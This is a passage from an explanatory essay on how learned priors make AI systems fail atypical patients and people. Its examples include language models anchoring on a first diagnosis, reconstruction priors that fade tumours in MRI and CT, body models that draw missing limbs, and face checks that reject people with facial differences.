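The comparison included only five physicians. The researchers wrote the questions to exploit a weakness they expected in language models, and they accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. The models date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, before most current reasoning models, so the 14-point gap may well have closed.

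Later studies still find models holding on to a first idea, although they measure it less directly. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models worked through cases in several rounds, receiving new results along the way. Evaluators describe one model that stuck to a diagnosis of infection through all three rounds and never identified the patient's relapsed bone-marrow cancer. In a case that every model found hard, another kept its diagnosis after new pathology results should have changed it. These selected examples don't show how often this happens.

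Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave a licensing exam in prenatal ultrasound to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4. The models scored 84–86% overall, between a mid-career doctor (80%) and a senior one (90%). On the 20 questions that describe a patient, the models scored 60–70% and the senior doctor scored 95%. The researchers conclude that models' medical knowledge exceeds their ability to apply it. However, the mid-career doctor scored 65% on the same 20 questions, and the models did very well on longer cases presented as a series of linked questions. The exam also wasn't designed to contradict expectations, so it can't show that priors caused the errors.

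### Language models that help to find rare diseases

Several studies find language models useful for diagnosing rare diseases, which suggests that their priors don't always prevail. Patients with rare diseases wait about six years on average for a confirmed diagnosis, and no doctor can know thousands of such diseases well. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones that other language models had written from disease descriptions.

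Seventy-six physicians completed a randomised trial of RaDaR. Each diagnosed five cases, either with internet search alone or with search and RaDaR. The group with RaDaR was right 49% of the time and the group with search alone 28%, and the two took about equally long. Without any help, both groups had been right only 12–13% of the time.

The researchers also ran RaDaR on the past hospital records of 113 patients, one visit at a time. In 61% of cases, its list of up to ten possible diseases included the right one before the doctors first recorded suspecting it. One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and blood tests for genetic causes were negative. RaDaR suggested the right group of disorders at the first visit, and the doctors considered it at the fourth. But counting any match in a list of up to ten is a generous standard, and nobody knows whether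 the doctors would have acted on the suggestion.

RaDaR reduced the number of wrong diagnoses in the trial, but it made physicians more confident in the ones that remained. When physicians were wrong, those using RaDaR reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of cases, compared with 27.1% for those using search alone.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies with 39,529 cases. On average, the models ranked the right disease first in 43.3% of cases. Systems with extra help, such as a literature search or special training, reached 52.5%, while plain language models reached 35.4%. These figures are probably too high, because in 18 of the 19 evaluations the test cases may have been in the models' training data. None of the studies followed new patients.

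Results were much worse for the least known diseases. Accuracy averaged 52.0% on one widely used set of cases and 21.7% on another, where over half of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. In outside tests, one specially trained model was 47.6% accurate on diseases in its training data and 7.0% accurate on others.

### Why one contrary detail can be harder than a rare disease

A well-described rare disease usually leaves several clues that all point to it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100,000, and a patient has five independent findings that are each 20 times as common in people with the disease as in everyone else. Together, the findings multiply the odds of the disease by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which raises its probability to 97%. If a model gives one finding only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, the probability is still 88%.

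In a trap case, most of the evidence points the wrong way. Suppose two diseases are equally common, and four findings each favour the familiar one by 5 to 1, or 625 to 1 together. A fifth finding favours the other disease by 10,000 to 1. At full weight, it makes the other disease 94% probable. At half weight, it counts for only 100 to 1, and the probability drops to 14%, which makes the familiar disease the more likely diagnosis.

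The arithmetic also depends on the model having learned what a disease looks like. Otherwise it can't give much weight to a finding, even one that is 20 times as common in people who have the disease. That is probably why accuracy fell sharply on diseases missing from the training data. It also explains why accuracy on diseases without any real training cases rose by 7.3 points when Chen, Zhou and colleagues added synthetic cases to a smaller model's training. Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between unusual content, which questions about rare diseases test, and unusual reasoning, which their own questions test, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

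Training RaDaR only on rare-disease cases also shifted its prior away from common diseases. That suits a specialist hospital where patients arrive after years without a diagnosis, but it could mislead doctors in a general clinic, where most people with odd symptoms have something common. All 113 patients in the study of past records had a confirmed rare disease, so the study couldn't measure how often RaDaR would suggest a rare disease for someone who doesn't have one.

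## Image reconstruction that removes real abnormalities

The medical models described so far worked from finished images in which the abnormality was visible. A scanner records raw signals, and a reconstruction program turns them into an image. If the program relies on a prior learned from healthy anatomy, it can make a tumour look fainter or remove it from the image before anyone reads the scan.

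### Why fast scans leave gaps

An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, the striped patterns of different widths that add up to the image. Wide stripes carry the broad shapes, and narrow ones carry edges and fine detail. Collecting them is slow, so a standard brain examination takes 20 to 30 minutes. A scan with an acceleration factor of R collects only 1/R of the frequencies (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025, *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*). Many hospitals use factors of 2 to 4, and better reconstruction could shorten a brain examination to 5 or 10 minutes. Treating the missing frequencies as zero doesn't work because it produces overlapping copies of the anatomy, an effect called aliasing.

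CT builds an image from X-ray projections at many angles. Each projection adds to the patient's radiation dose, so using fewer can lower the dose (Kim and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). In one simulation from their paper, *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, 11 projections supply 242 readings for an image of 784 pixels. Infinitely many images fit those readings, so the program needs a prior.

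An older choice is *total variation*, a hand-written preference for images made of even patches with few edges. Newer programs often use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures like those it was trained on. To reconstruct a scan, the program removes the noise in many small steps and usually adjusts the picture to better match the measurements as it does so. Each run starts from different noise and gives a different plausible image, called a sample. If the training pictures show mostly normal anatomy, the model fills gaps in the measurements with normal anatomy.

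### Well-measured, weakly measured and unmeasured components

The standard measurement model is

y = Ax + noise

where x is the true image, y is the list of readings, and A describes how the scanner turns one into the other.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the scanner records only their sum, which is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. The sum is a well-measured component of the image. The difference between the pixels is an unmeasured component, so the prior determines it in the finished image. If the scanner also picked up a faint, noisy trace of the difference, that component would be weakly measured. A larger image likewise splits into as many components as it has pixels. Each component is a pattern that may extend over the whole image, such as one of the striped patterns in MRI.

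Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*, rate each component by a ratio of two variances:

r = variance among normal images ÷ variance of the measurement noise

If the scanner responds to a component with strength s, and the raw readings have noise variance σ², then the noise variance for that component is σ²/s². A weak response therefore gives a noisy measurement and a low r. For an unmeasured component, s and r are both zero.

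### How a lesion fades

If both the prior and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate of a component is

estimate = normal average + r/(1 + r) × (reading − normal average)

This is the precision-weighted average again, written in terms of r. Suppose a tumour raises one component 40 units above its normal average. If r is zero, the reading has no effect on the estimate. If r is 1, the estimate rises by only 20 units on average. If r is 9, meaning that normal images vary three times as widely as the noise, it rises by 36 units on average.

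This shrinkage suits healthy patients but not patients with tumours, whom the prior omits. Most tumours have parts in all three kinds of component, so they are more likely to fade than to vanish. Learned models don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the formula is only a guide to their behaviour.

The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. Tricard and colleagues show that exact Bayesian intervals in this setting have the correct coverage on average over the population but can miss the true value when a component is far from normal. Their formula implies that when r is 9 and a component lies six standard deviations from the normal average, a 90% interval contains the true value in only about 40% of scans.

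### Why samples that agree can overstate certainty

A program can draw several sample images from the same readings and use the spread between them to measure uncertainty. But some samplers force every sample to match the readings exactly, so the samples all contain the same measurement noise and agree even where the readings are wrong. A program that looks for tumours may treat this agreement as certainty and raise a false alarm over a small difference that noise could explain.

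Tricard and colleagues tested eight samplers on MRI components that the scanner measures well. On average, the samplers' 90% intervals contained the true value only 68.3% of the time. The figure was 32.0% for DDNM and 90.6% for EDM.

The same problem occurs in other fields. DDRM, one of the eight samplers, was also overconfident in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which tested ways to fill in missing readings from a particle detector. In *Diffusion Priors for Plasma Tomography* (2026), the spread between samples correctly indicated where the errors were but understated their size. According to work described in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026), samplers with similar image quality can differ greatly in the uncertainty they report, so a good image does not guarantee an accurate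 uncertainty estimate.

### Selective anchoring

Tricard and colleagues propose a repair called selective anchoring, which stops the prior from changing whatever the scanner measured well. It has five steps:

1. Split the image into components and calculate r for each, using the scanner's known physics, its noise level and a set of normal images.
2. Select the components whose r is above a cutoff, which must be at least 1.
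3. Set these components to the values that the scanner measured.
4. Let the generative model fill in everything else, restoring the selected components as it goes.
5. Account for the noise in the selected components, either by adding its known variance to the final test for a tumour or by giving each sample its own randomly perturbed copy of the readings.

Using a reading directly gives a noisier result than the Bayesian estimate. For bell curves, it multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/r. The variance doubles when r is 1 but rises by only 11% when r is 9, so the method adds little noise where the scanner measures well.

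Tricard and colleagues prove two guarantees for the protected components. If a scanner measured the same patient many times, the reconstructions would on average show the lesion's full strength in those components, and a 90% interval would contain the true value 90% of the time. Both guarantees hold however poor the generative model is, and they hold for each patient separately, so rare anatomy gets the same protection as common anatomy.

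The proof assumes a known linear measurement model and Gaussian noise of known strength. It doesn't extend to individual pixels, which mix protected and generated components. Even with anchoring, the samples' 90% intervals for pixels inside brain tumours contained the true value only 59–84% of the time, depending on the sampler.

### The brain-tumour test

The main test used brain scans with real tumours that experts had outlined. The generative models had trained only on tumour-free slices. Tricard and colleagues simulated a fast MRI scan that collects 64 of the 256 lines of frequencies in a full scan. They reconstructed 661 slices with tumours and 701 without, from 60 patients.

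The program looked for tumours by comparing each reconstruction with an estimate of how the same brain would look if healthy. It made this estimate by erasing alternate squares of a simple reconstruction, like the black squares of a chessboard, and having a model trained on healthy tissue fill them in. It then did the same for the other squares. The table gives averages over the eight samplers, with the noise variance added in the final test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen slice with a tumour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

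| | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Tumours found, allowing one false mark per four slices | 38.8% | 47.5% |
| Same, for tumours of 11–23 mm | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| Same, for tumours of 45 mm or more | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Tumour contrast kept | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Well-measured components within their 90% interval | 68.3% | 90.0% |

The samplers kept nearly all of the tumours' contrast without anchoring, which added only about one percentage point. The prior had therefore hardly "healed" the tumours in this test, and most of the gain in detection probably came from more accurate uncertainty estimates. The results for individual samplers fit this explanation. With alarm thresholds set in advance on healthy scans, the badly overconfident DDNM detected tumours in 2.3% of the affected slices without anchoring and 43.5% with it. EDM, whose intervals were already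 accurate, gained only 3.9 percentage points.

Fading was more obvious in CT scans with artificial lesions. Two samplers that don't repeatedly correct the image towards the measurements kept 61–62% of the lesions' contrast, and anchoring raised this to 78–79%. Four others that do kept 72–85%, and anchoring added at most 2.5 percentage points. More noise also made fading worse, as the formula predicts. When the researchers made the MRI noise eight times as strong, the four samplers they tested kept only 72–84% of tumour contrast, and anchoring restored 1.8–10 percentage points.

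Changing the prior is another way to repair the problem. Tricard and colleagues retrained the models with tumours in 66% of the training slices. At normal noise and without anchoring, this raised the contrast that the samplers kept by 2.3 to 5 points. It also helped the models recover parts of tumours that the scan hadn't measured, which anchoring cannot do. With the new prior and four times the normal noise, anchoring increased the error inside tumours for all four samplers tested. Adding good examples of an abnormality to the training data, where they exist, may therefore help more than anchoring. Anchoring is more useful when nobody has collected such examples.

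All the scans were simulated. The researchers calculated the MRI readings from finished images, using the same A that the reconstruction assumed. This favours a method that relies on A being accurate. In a test of photoacoustic imaging, which forms pictures from the sound that tissue emits when light heats it, the error in A was about ten times the noise, and anchoring made lesions less accurate for all three samplers. In CT, underestimating the noise by 20% raised the false alarm rate to 13–18%.

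The results also depend on the estimate of the healthy brain, which can keep part of a tumour or alter normal tissue. For a detector that doesn't need such an estimate, anchoring raised the AUROC from 83.7% to 93.7%, above the 84.6% in the main test.

### Faces in a knee scan

Selective anchoring decides separately for each component whether the prior may change it. Many programs instead use a single weight, λ, to set how strongly the measurements correct the image. Glaszner and Zach (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, studied programs that repeat the step

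new image = old image + λ × correction towards the measurements

At λ = 0 the program ignores the scan and draws whatever its model has learned to draw. The usual setting is 1. (Some other programs put λ on the prior instead, so that a larger value means less trust in the data.)

Glaszner and Zach trained diffusion models on celebrity portraits and used them to reconstruct a slice of a knee from an incomplete MRI scan. Faces appeared in the knee only when λ, the weight on each correction toward the scan data, was very small. With λ between 0.01 and 0.05, no faces appeared, but traces of aliasing remained. Even a small weight has a large effect because the program makes the correction 500 times.

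At the usual setting, models trained on faces reconstructed unfamiliar kinds of scan, such as brain scans, better than models trained on knee scans did. They often did better on ordinary knees too. The researchers attribute this to portraits and scans having similar edges and textures, although their large shapes are very different. Smaller networks, some of which look only at small patches, also did better on unfamiliar scans. A prior about local texture may therefore be safer for atypical patients than one about whole organs.

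The experiment on λ used a single slice and simulated readings without noise, so giving the readings full weight did not degrade the image. In a real scan, a high λ also copies noise into the image. A healthy-looking ligament in place of a torn one is also harder to spot than a face in a knee. The correction acts only on components that the scanner measured, so the rest of the image depends on the prior whatever the value of λ.

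### The 2026 stability benchmark

Generative priors did less well in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026), which reconstructed CT images of walnuts from 128 projections using priors trained on human organs, random ellipses or celebrity faces. Three of the four generative methods did worse than total variation with all three training sets. The fourth, DiffPIR, beat total variation when trained on faces but failed when trained on organs or ellipses. The only method consistently more accurate than total variation was a learned prior with about 10,000 parameters, compared with about 80 million in the diffusion models. This fits Glaszner and Zach's finding that smaller models work better on unfamiliar images.

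Denker and colleagues also measured whether each finished image agreed with the scan. They calculated the readings the image should have produced, compared them with the actual readings, and divided the squared mismatch by the amount expected from noise alone. A result well above 1 means the image doesn't fit the measurements. With 32 projections and a prior trained on walnuts, a sampler called DPS scored 5.4. It also did not become more accurate as the researchers reduced the noise to zero, while total variation approached the true image. This pattern suggests that DPS gave the prior too much weight.

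An image can pass this check and still be wrong. With 16 projections, DiffPIR scored 0.63 but added realistic structures that the walnut didn't contain. The scan hadn't captured enough information to rule them out. Simpler methods tended to blur the same areas, which Denker and colleagues consider less harmful because a reader can see that something is missing.

The danger therefore depends on what the scan leaves out. Denker and colleagues distinguish scans limited mainly by noise, scans whose gaps can be filled in only one plausible way using general knowledge, and scans that fit several different plausible images. They place the walnut scans with 128 projections in the first two groups and those with 8 projections in the third, where a generative model has to make up missing detail.

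Learned priors can add false lesions as well as remove real ones. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) tested a small learned prior on simple images unlike those it had trained on. The prior produced 0.43 false lesion-like blobs per image, compared with 0.03 for total variation. On real CT slices, however, it made inserted lesions easier to detect than total variation did under all nine combinations of dose and number of projections, and the difference was significant in six. The learned prior was never significantly better than a smoothed version of the standard direct method, which uses no learned prior.

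The total variation method did worse than the learned prior on lesions, even though its pixel-by-pixel accuracy was about the same. Anchoring lowered a standard measure of similarity to the true image from 0.950 to 0.804, mainly because it kept measurement noise, but the program found more tumours with it. A hospital that chooses software by overall image quality could therefore pick a program that is worse at finding disease.

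Training on more varied scans is another possible fix. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Distribution Diffusion Priors-Driven Iterative Reconstruction for Sparse-View CT*, trained one model on several datasets from different scanners and body regions. During training they randomly hid which dataset an image came from, to help the model learn anatomy the datasets share. The model outperformed other methods on datasets not used in training. This approach should help with an unfamiliar scanner, but a rare lesion may be missing from every training dataset.

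### Comparing reconstructions from different measurements

A program can also look for signs that a patient doesn't fit its prior. Kim and Fridovich-Keil propose reconstructing the same scan several times, each time from a different subset of the measurements, and checking how much the images differ.

The shrinkage formula suggests why this could work. Suppose a component is measured with r = 9 in one subset and r = 1 in another. If a tumour raises it by 40 units, the first reconstruction shows a rise of about 36 and the second a rise of about 20. If the component has its normal average value, both reconstructions show that value apart from noise. A departure from normal therefore makes the reconstructions differ. Samples from a single set of readings don't show this difference because they all share the same measurements.

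To test the idea, Kim and Fridovich-Keil trained a prior only on handwritten zeros and used it to reconstruct all ten digits from simulated CT projections. They repeated each simulated scan ten times with new random measurements, which is easier than dividing up one real scan. Reconstructions of the unfamiliar digits varied more and were less accurate than those of zeros. The difference was largest with 11 projections, the fewest tested, where the prior had the most influence.

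The check can raise a false alarm when an ordinary image is unusually noisy. It also can't detect an abnormality that leaves no trace in the measurements, since every subset of them then produces the same normal-looking image. A prior strong enough to override the measurements could also make the reconstructions agree on a wrong image. When the reconstructions disagree, Kim and Fridovich-Keil suggest taking more measurements until they agree.

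## Body and face models applied to people with limb loss or facial differences

Software that recovers a person's body from a photograph also has too few measurements and relies on a prior for the rest. The scan programs could represent a tumour, even when they made it fainter, but most body models cannot represent a missing forearm, so they draw a complete arm whatever the photograph shows.

### How software recovers a body from a photograph

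The simplest programs, called pose estimators, mark a person's joints in a picture. They usually use the 17 points defined by the COCO image dataset, which include the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. The program gives a position and a confidence for each point.

*Mesh recovery* builds the body's surface in three dimensions. Most programs do this by adjusting a template. *AJAHR* (Cho, Choi and Choi, 2025) uses a common template, SMPL, which has 6,890 surface points around a skeleton of 24 joints. Ten numbers set the body's shape, and a rotation at each joint sets its pose. The joints form a tree, so turning the shoulder also moves the elbow and the hand. Some programs use a neural network to predict all these numbers at once. Others start with a rough guess and adjust it until the template matches the person in the picture.

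Many 3D poses can produce the same flat image (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *VLM-Guided Group Preference Alignment for Diffusion-based Human Mesh Recovery*). For example, an arm that looks short may be pointing at the camera. Programs choose among the possible poses using a prior learned from recordings of people moving, nearly all of whom have four complete limbs. Cho and colleagues cite a review of 704 public datasets of human movement, none of which included disabled people doing sports or everyday tasks.

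### Why the software draws a limb that isn't there

Suppose p is the position of a point on the hand, measured from the elbow. To bend the elbow, the template moves that point to

new position = R × p

where R is a rotation matrix. A rotation changes a point's direction from the joint but not its distance, so the forearm keeps its length in every pose. The ten shape numbers can make the whole body larger or thinner, but they can't delete part of it. A missing forearm is therefore an excluded hypothesis, and a sharper photograph won't help.

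The program still has to place the missing limb somewhere. When Cho and colleagues tested existing programs on people with limb loss, the programs often showed an amputated leg as folded in front views, probably because that is the closest match the template allows. The errors also distorted the pose of the rest of the body. The programs had already received extra training on synthetic pictures of amputees, so new examples alone did not overcome the template.

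Pose estimators have a similar problem. *InclusiveVidPose* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows ViTPose, a standard model, placing one person's missing wrist on the torso and marking another's prosthesis as a natural ankle.

A developer who relied on the usual test scores would see no sign of such mistakes. COCO's scoring ignores joints without a label, so inventing a wrist doesn't lower a model's score. The largest version of ViTPose, trained only on COCO, scored 81.5 out of 100 on the standard joints of people in the InclusiveVidPose videos, most of whom have limb differences, compared with 78.8 on COCO's own pictures. Of the 20 models that Du and colleagues tested this way, 16 scored higher on the videos. The two sets differ in other ways, so the higher scores don't mean that people with limb loss are easier to analyse.

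### Hidden limbs and missing limbs

An arm held behind the back can look the same in a photograph as an arm that ends at the elbow. Hidden arms are far more common, so the better guess is that the arm is hidden, unless the picture clearly shows where the limb ends.

Ordinary training data doesn't teach a model to use this evidence. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* that the usual labels can show that a joint is visible, hidden or uncertain, but can't show that it doesn't exist. Training then skips the missing joint, as the scoring does.

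Video should make the distinction easier, because a hidden arm eventually comes into view. The people who labelled the videos for Du and colleagues used movement in this way. Yet two models designed for video did very badly, even after training on these labels. They scored about 80 out of 100 on wrists, 12 to 17 on the ends of residual legs, and less than 2 on the ends of residual arms. (A residual limb is the part that remains after an amputation, or that a person was born with.)

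Du and colleagues suggest that the models' use of neighbouring frames is the cause. Both models are built on the assumption that everyone has a complete skeleton, and they smooth their predictions over time to handle brief blur or occlusion. If a model predicts a hand that isn't there early in a clip, the smoothing carries it into later frames. Models that process each frame separately can recover once the end of the limb is clearly visible. The researchers didn't test this explanation by switching the smoothing off. If they are right, the assumption that bodies stay the same from one moment to the next makes the mistake harder to correct, even though that assumption is true of everyone.

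### LDPose and InclusiveVidPose: marking where a limb ends

The simplest fix is to give the model more body points to choose from. In *LDPose*, Ying, Du and colleagues (2025) labelled over 28,000 photographs showing about 73,000 people, some of them with complete limbs. They added eight points to the usual 17, marking where a limb ends above or below each elbow or knee. They also changed the training objective to contrast the end of a residual limb with the joints of a complete one.

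InclusiveVidPose uses the same 25 points for 313 videos of 398 people, about half of whom wear a prosthesis. An expert who assesses athletes' impairments for para-athletics trained the labellers.

To check whether models could tell real points from impossible ones, Du and colleagues introduced a measure called limb-specific confidence consistency. If an arm ends below the elbow, for instance, it has no wrist, so the model should have more confidence in the end of the limb than in a wrist. The measure is

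consistency = points with more confidence than every impossible alternative ÷ all labelled points

After training on the new videos, the 20 models scored between 54% and 74%. The largest ViTPose reached 73.6%, so for more than a quarter of the points, it assigned at least as much confidence to a joint that couldn't exist as to the point itself.

Adding the eight points lets a model represent a limb that ends early. The largest ViTPose located the ends of residual limbs almost as accurately as ordinary joints (84.2 against 86.7), so weak perception doesn't seem to be its main remaining problem. It often found the right place but also assigned high confidence to a joint that wasn't there. One likely reason is that standard training treats each point separately, so the model doesn't have to choose between the end of the limb and the missing joint.

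When Du and colleagues trained models on COCO and the new videos together, the results for people with complete limbs varied widely. The largest ViTPose scored 79.1 on COCO, up from 78.8 after training on COCO alone, while the small YOLOX-Pose-S fell from 64.1 to 49.1. The researchers explain the losses by saying that the eight extra points use up some of a model's capacity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the large Swin-L model's score fell by about 10, while that of RTMPose-T, one of the smallest, fell by only 0.6.

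### ProPose: biological, prosthetic and absent joints

LDPose has no labels for prostheses. The earlier *ProGait* (Yin, Yang and Liu, 2025) does, but it labels a prosthetic knee as an ordinary knee. This works for a device shaped like a leg, but not for a running blade, which has no ankle.

Qi and colleagues combined the two approaches in a dataset called ProPose, which labels every limb joint as biological, prosthetic or absent. They also added points for the heels, toes and fingertips, so a prosthetic arm can have fingertips without an elbow or wrist. An absent joint has no position, but its label indicates to the model that the joint is visibly missing from the picture.

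Prosthetic elbows made up 0.19% of the elbows labelled in LDPose's photographs. To get more examples, the researchers used Google's image generator, Nano Banana, to change the poses of people in 1,370 photographs from the web. They discarded about 62% of the results, mostly for visible errors or impossible limbs, and kept the remaining 9,558. This raised the share of prosthetic elbows to 5.81%.

They also reweighted the training examples. If a joint type has N examples, each gets a weight proportional to 1/√N, so the type's total weight is proportional to √N. With 10,000 biological elbows and 100 prosthetic ones, the imbalance shrinks from 100:1 to 10:1. This weakens the learned prior that an elbow is biological. Another term in the training objective makes incompatible points on the same limb compete, which addresses the problem the consistency measure exposed.

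The table shows how often a mid-sized ViTPose identified each type correctly. All the test pictures were real photographs.

| Training | Biological | Prosthetic | Absent | Ends of residual limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98.2% | 55.1% | 56.6% | 39.1% |
| Real and synthetic pictures | 97.8% | 63.3% | 58.5% | 40.7% |
| The same, with the new training objective | 97.5% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 64.0% |

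The new objective helped this model more than the synthetic pictures did. In another model, RTMPose-M, the pictures raised accuracy on prosthetic joints from 63.5% to 79.8%, while the objective added 2.7 points. The accuracy of joint positions hardly changed in either model.

The small drop from 98.2% to 97.5% on biological joints can add many errors because these joints are by far the most common type. If one joint in 1,000 in a crowd is prosthetic and the rates in the table apply, then among 100,000 joints the full repair would correctly identify about 20 more prosthetic joints but mislabel about 700 more biological ones. That trade may be worthwhile in a rehabilitation clinic but not in software that counts pedestrians.

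The best model, a larger ViTPose, identified 92.3% of prosthetic joints and 85.9% of absent ones. It also identified 90.2% of prosthetic joints in frames from ProGait, which it had not trained on. ProGait's videos show only four people, all with above-knee amputations, so they provide little evidence about prosthetic arms.

### AJAHR: removing a limb from a 3D template

Cho and colleagues remove a limb without rebuilding the 3D template by replacing the rotation matrix at the amputated joint, and at every joint beyond it, with a matrix of zeros. In the formula above, R × p is then zero for every point p, so the whole limb collapses into the joint. Ordinary fitting never produces this result because a matrix of zeros isn't a rotation.

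Their system, AJAHR, uses a classifier to determine when to do this. The classifier takes the photograph and the joints marked by a pose estimator, and labels each limb as complete or missing from one of three joints onward. If it labels any limb as missing, AJAHR switches to a set of learned poses that includes amputees. The researchers trained AJAHR partly on more than a million synthetic images, which they made by taking bodies that other software had fitted to existing photographs, removing limbs, and placing the results on new backgrounds.

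On synthetic test images, the classifier found 92.2% of amputations, but about a quarter of the amputations it reported weren't there. On photographs of people partly hidden by objects, it was right 95.6% of the time, which may not be good enough for everyday use. Suppose it is used on 100,000 partly hidden people, of whom 100 have lost a limb, and it wrongly reports an amputation for 4.4% of the rest. It would find 92 of the 100 amputees and wrongly report an amputation for about 4,400 other people. A classifier that works well on a test set with many amputees can therefore need a much stronger prior against amputation in general use.

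The main test used photographs of amputees from the web, some edited with the same method as the training images. AJAHR's joint positions were off by 129 mm on average, compared with 146 mm for TokenHMR, the system it builds on. But before scoring, the researchers gave every program the correct list of missing parts and removed those parts from its output, so the comparison shows how well each program posed the rest of the body, not whether AJAHR could detect the missing limb. In another set of results, which seems to rely on the classifier's own decisions, AJAHR's error was 144 mm.

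For people with complete limbs, the average body-surface error on one standard test rose slightly, from 90.2 mm with TokenHMR to 95.3 mm, although the joint-position error fell by about 1 mm. On another test, both errors fell slightly.

### ResiHMR: letting a limb end between joints

Most amputations leave part of a limb beyond the last remaining joint. AJAHR can't represent this because it can only end a limb at a joint. *ResiHMR* (Ying, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines a picture from the AJAHR paper in which the system removed a person's left leg from the knee down. Another photograph and an expert in disability and movement confirmed that the person has a residual limb below that knee. AJAHR was meant to correct models that assume intact limbs, but its own assumption about where limbs end erased a real part of this person's body. This is a single example chosen by the makers of a rival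 system, who couldn't run a fuller comparison because AJAHR's code was not public at the time.

ResiHMR treats the remaining length of a limb as another number to fit. In simplified form, the end of a lower leg is at

end = knee + λ × (ankle − knee)

where λ is the fraction of the lower leg that remains. If λ is 0.4, the leg ends 40% of the way from the knee to where the ankle would be. The program starts with an ordinary full-body fit, then uses the end of the limb marked in the photograph to estimate λ. It also uses typical body proportions, since the photograph alone doesn't determine depth. Finally, it cuts away the surface beyond that point and closes the gap with a smooth, rounded end.

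On 255 photographs of people with limb loss, *ResiHMR* reduced the average position error of the remaining joints by about 9% compared with SMPLify-X, the fitting program it extends. The overlap between the model's outline and the person's rose from 0.662 to 0.703, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Experts also rated the bodies it produced as more plausible. For people with complete limbs, any harm should depend mainly on how often the software that marks limb ends marks one that isn't there.

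These measurements compare flat images because no one had 3D scans of residual limbs. *ResiHMR* includes a case where the body fits well from the front, but the side view shows the hands in front of the torso when they should be resting on the hips. Residual limbs with irregular shapes also come out too smooth, because the program models the end of the limb as rounded. This error is much milder than drawing a whole leg, but it could matter to someone fitting a prosthesis.

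The mesh programs in these comparisons may not reflect the latest ones, so the size of the errors could differ for newer software. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, February 2026) reported better results than earlier systems for recovering a body from a single image.

Each repair still leaves some bodies out:

| | Where a limb can end | How it represents a prosthesis | What it leaves out |
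|---|---|---|---|
| LDPose | Above or below an elbow or knee | It doesn't | Missing fingers, depth |
| InclusiveVidPose | Above or below an elbow or knee | Outlines it and records which limb has one | The prosthesis's joints, missing fingers, depth |
| ProPose | Above or below an elbow or knee | Marks its joints and tip | Individual fingers, depth |
| AJAHR | At a joint | It doesn't | Partial limb segments, missing fingers |
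| ResiHMR | Anywhere between two joints | It doesn't | Irregular shapes of residual limbs |

None of the five can represent an additional limb or a sixth finger.

### Face checks that reject a real face

Face-based identity checks usually have to find a face, confirm it belongs to a live person, and match it to a stored picture. The second step, *liveness detection*, is meant to stop people from using a photograph or mask, and may ask the user to blink, smile or turn their head. People with facial differences, such as scars, paralysis or an unusual bone structure, can fail any of these steps.

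Autumn Gardiner has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a rare genetic condition that affects the muscles around the mouth. After getting married, she went to Connecticut's licensing office for a new driving licence. Wilkins, in *DMV’s AI System Says Woman Doesn’t Have a Human Face*, reports that the office's software rejected one photograph after another while other people watched. Gardiner said it was like being told she didn't have a human face. The article doesn't describe which test the photographs failed.

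Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* gives some idea of how common such problems are. The campaign group surveyed adults with facial differences in late 2024 and received 60 usable responses, mostly from the UK and US. Among those who had tried facial recognition in banking or similar secure apps, 14% said it never worked for them and 21% said it always worked. Automatic passport gates never worked for 12% of those who had tried them and always worked for 27%. Phone unlocking never worked for 8%.

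The survey is good evidence that some people are locked out, but not of how many. At most 60 people answered, so 14% means no more than eight people. Even with a random sample, eight out of 56 would mean the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. The group instead recruited participants through social media and partner organisations, and people who had had trouble may have been more likely to respond. The survey also had no comparison group, and participants often couldn't tell whether their face or an ordinary technical fault was to blame.

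Company figures for the whole population can't show how often a system fails people with facial differences. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes iProov's liveness check, which wrongly rejected 0.14% of attempts in laboratory certification tests. The certificate has no separate results for people with facial differences. Face Equality International cites an estimate of 72 million such people, about 0.9% of the world's population. If a system wrongly rejected 16% of them and no one else, its overall rejection rate would still be about 0.14%.

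A blink test can make a live person look like a fraud. Suppose one attempt in 100 is fraudulent, a photograph never blinks on request, and the designers assume that a live person fails to blink one time in 100. A failure to blink then raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 50%. For someone who can't close their eyes, a genuine attempt is as certain to fail as a fraudulent one, so the failure is no evidence of fraud and the probability should stay at 1%. The system gets this wrong because its model of a live person excludes people who can't blink.

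### Face software that misreads a face

Other programs detect the face but misinterpret it. One person in the survey has a permanently swollen eye, and passport photo booths and gates tell them to open their eyes and not wink. Another tried software that controls games with facial expressions, which registered their resting face as a sideways mouth movement and a partly closed eye. They could make the software less sensitive, but then had to exaggerate their expressions. Measuring movements from the user's own resting face would address the cause more directly.

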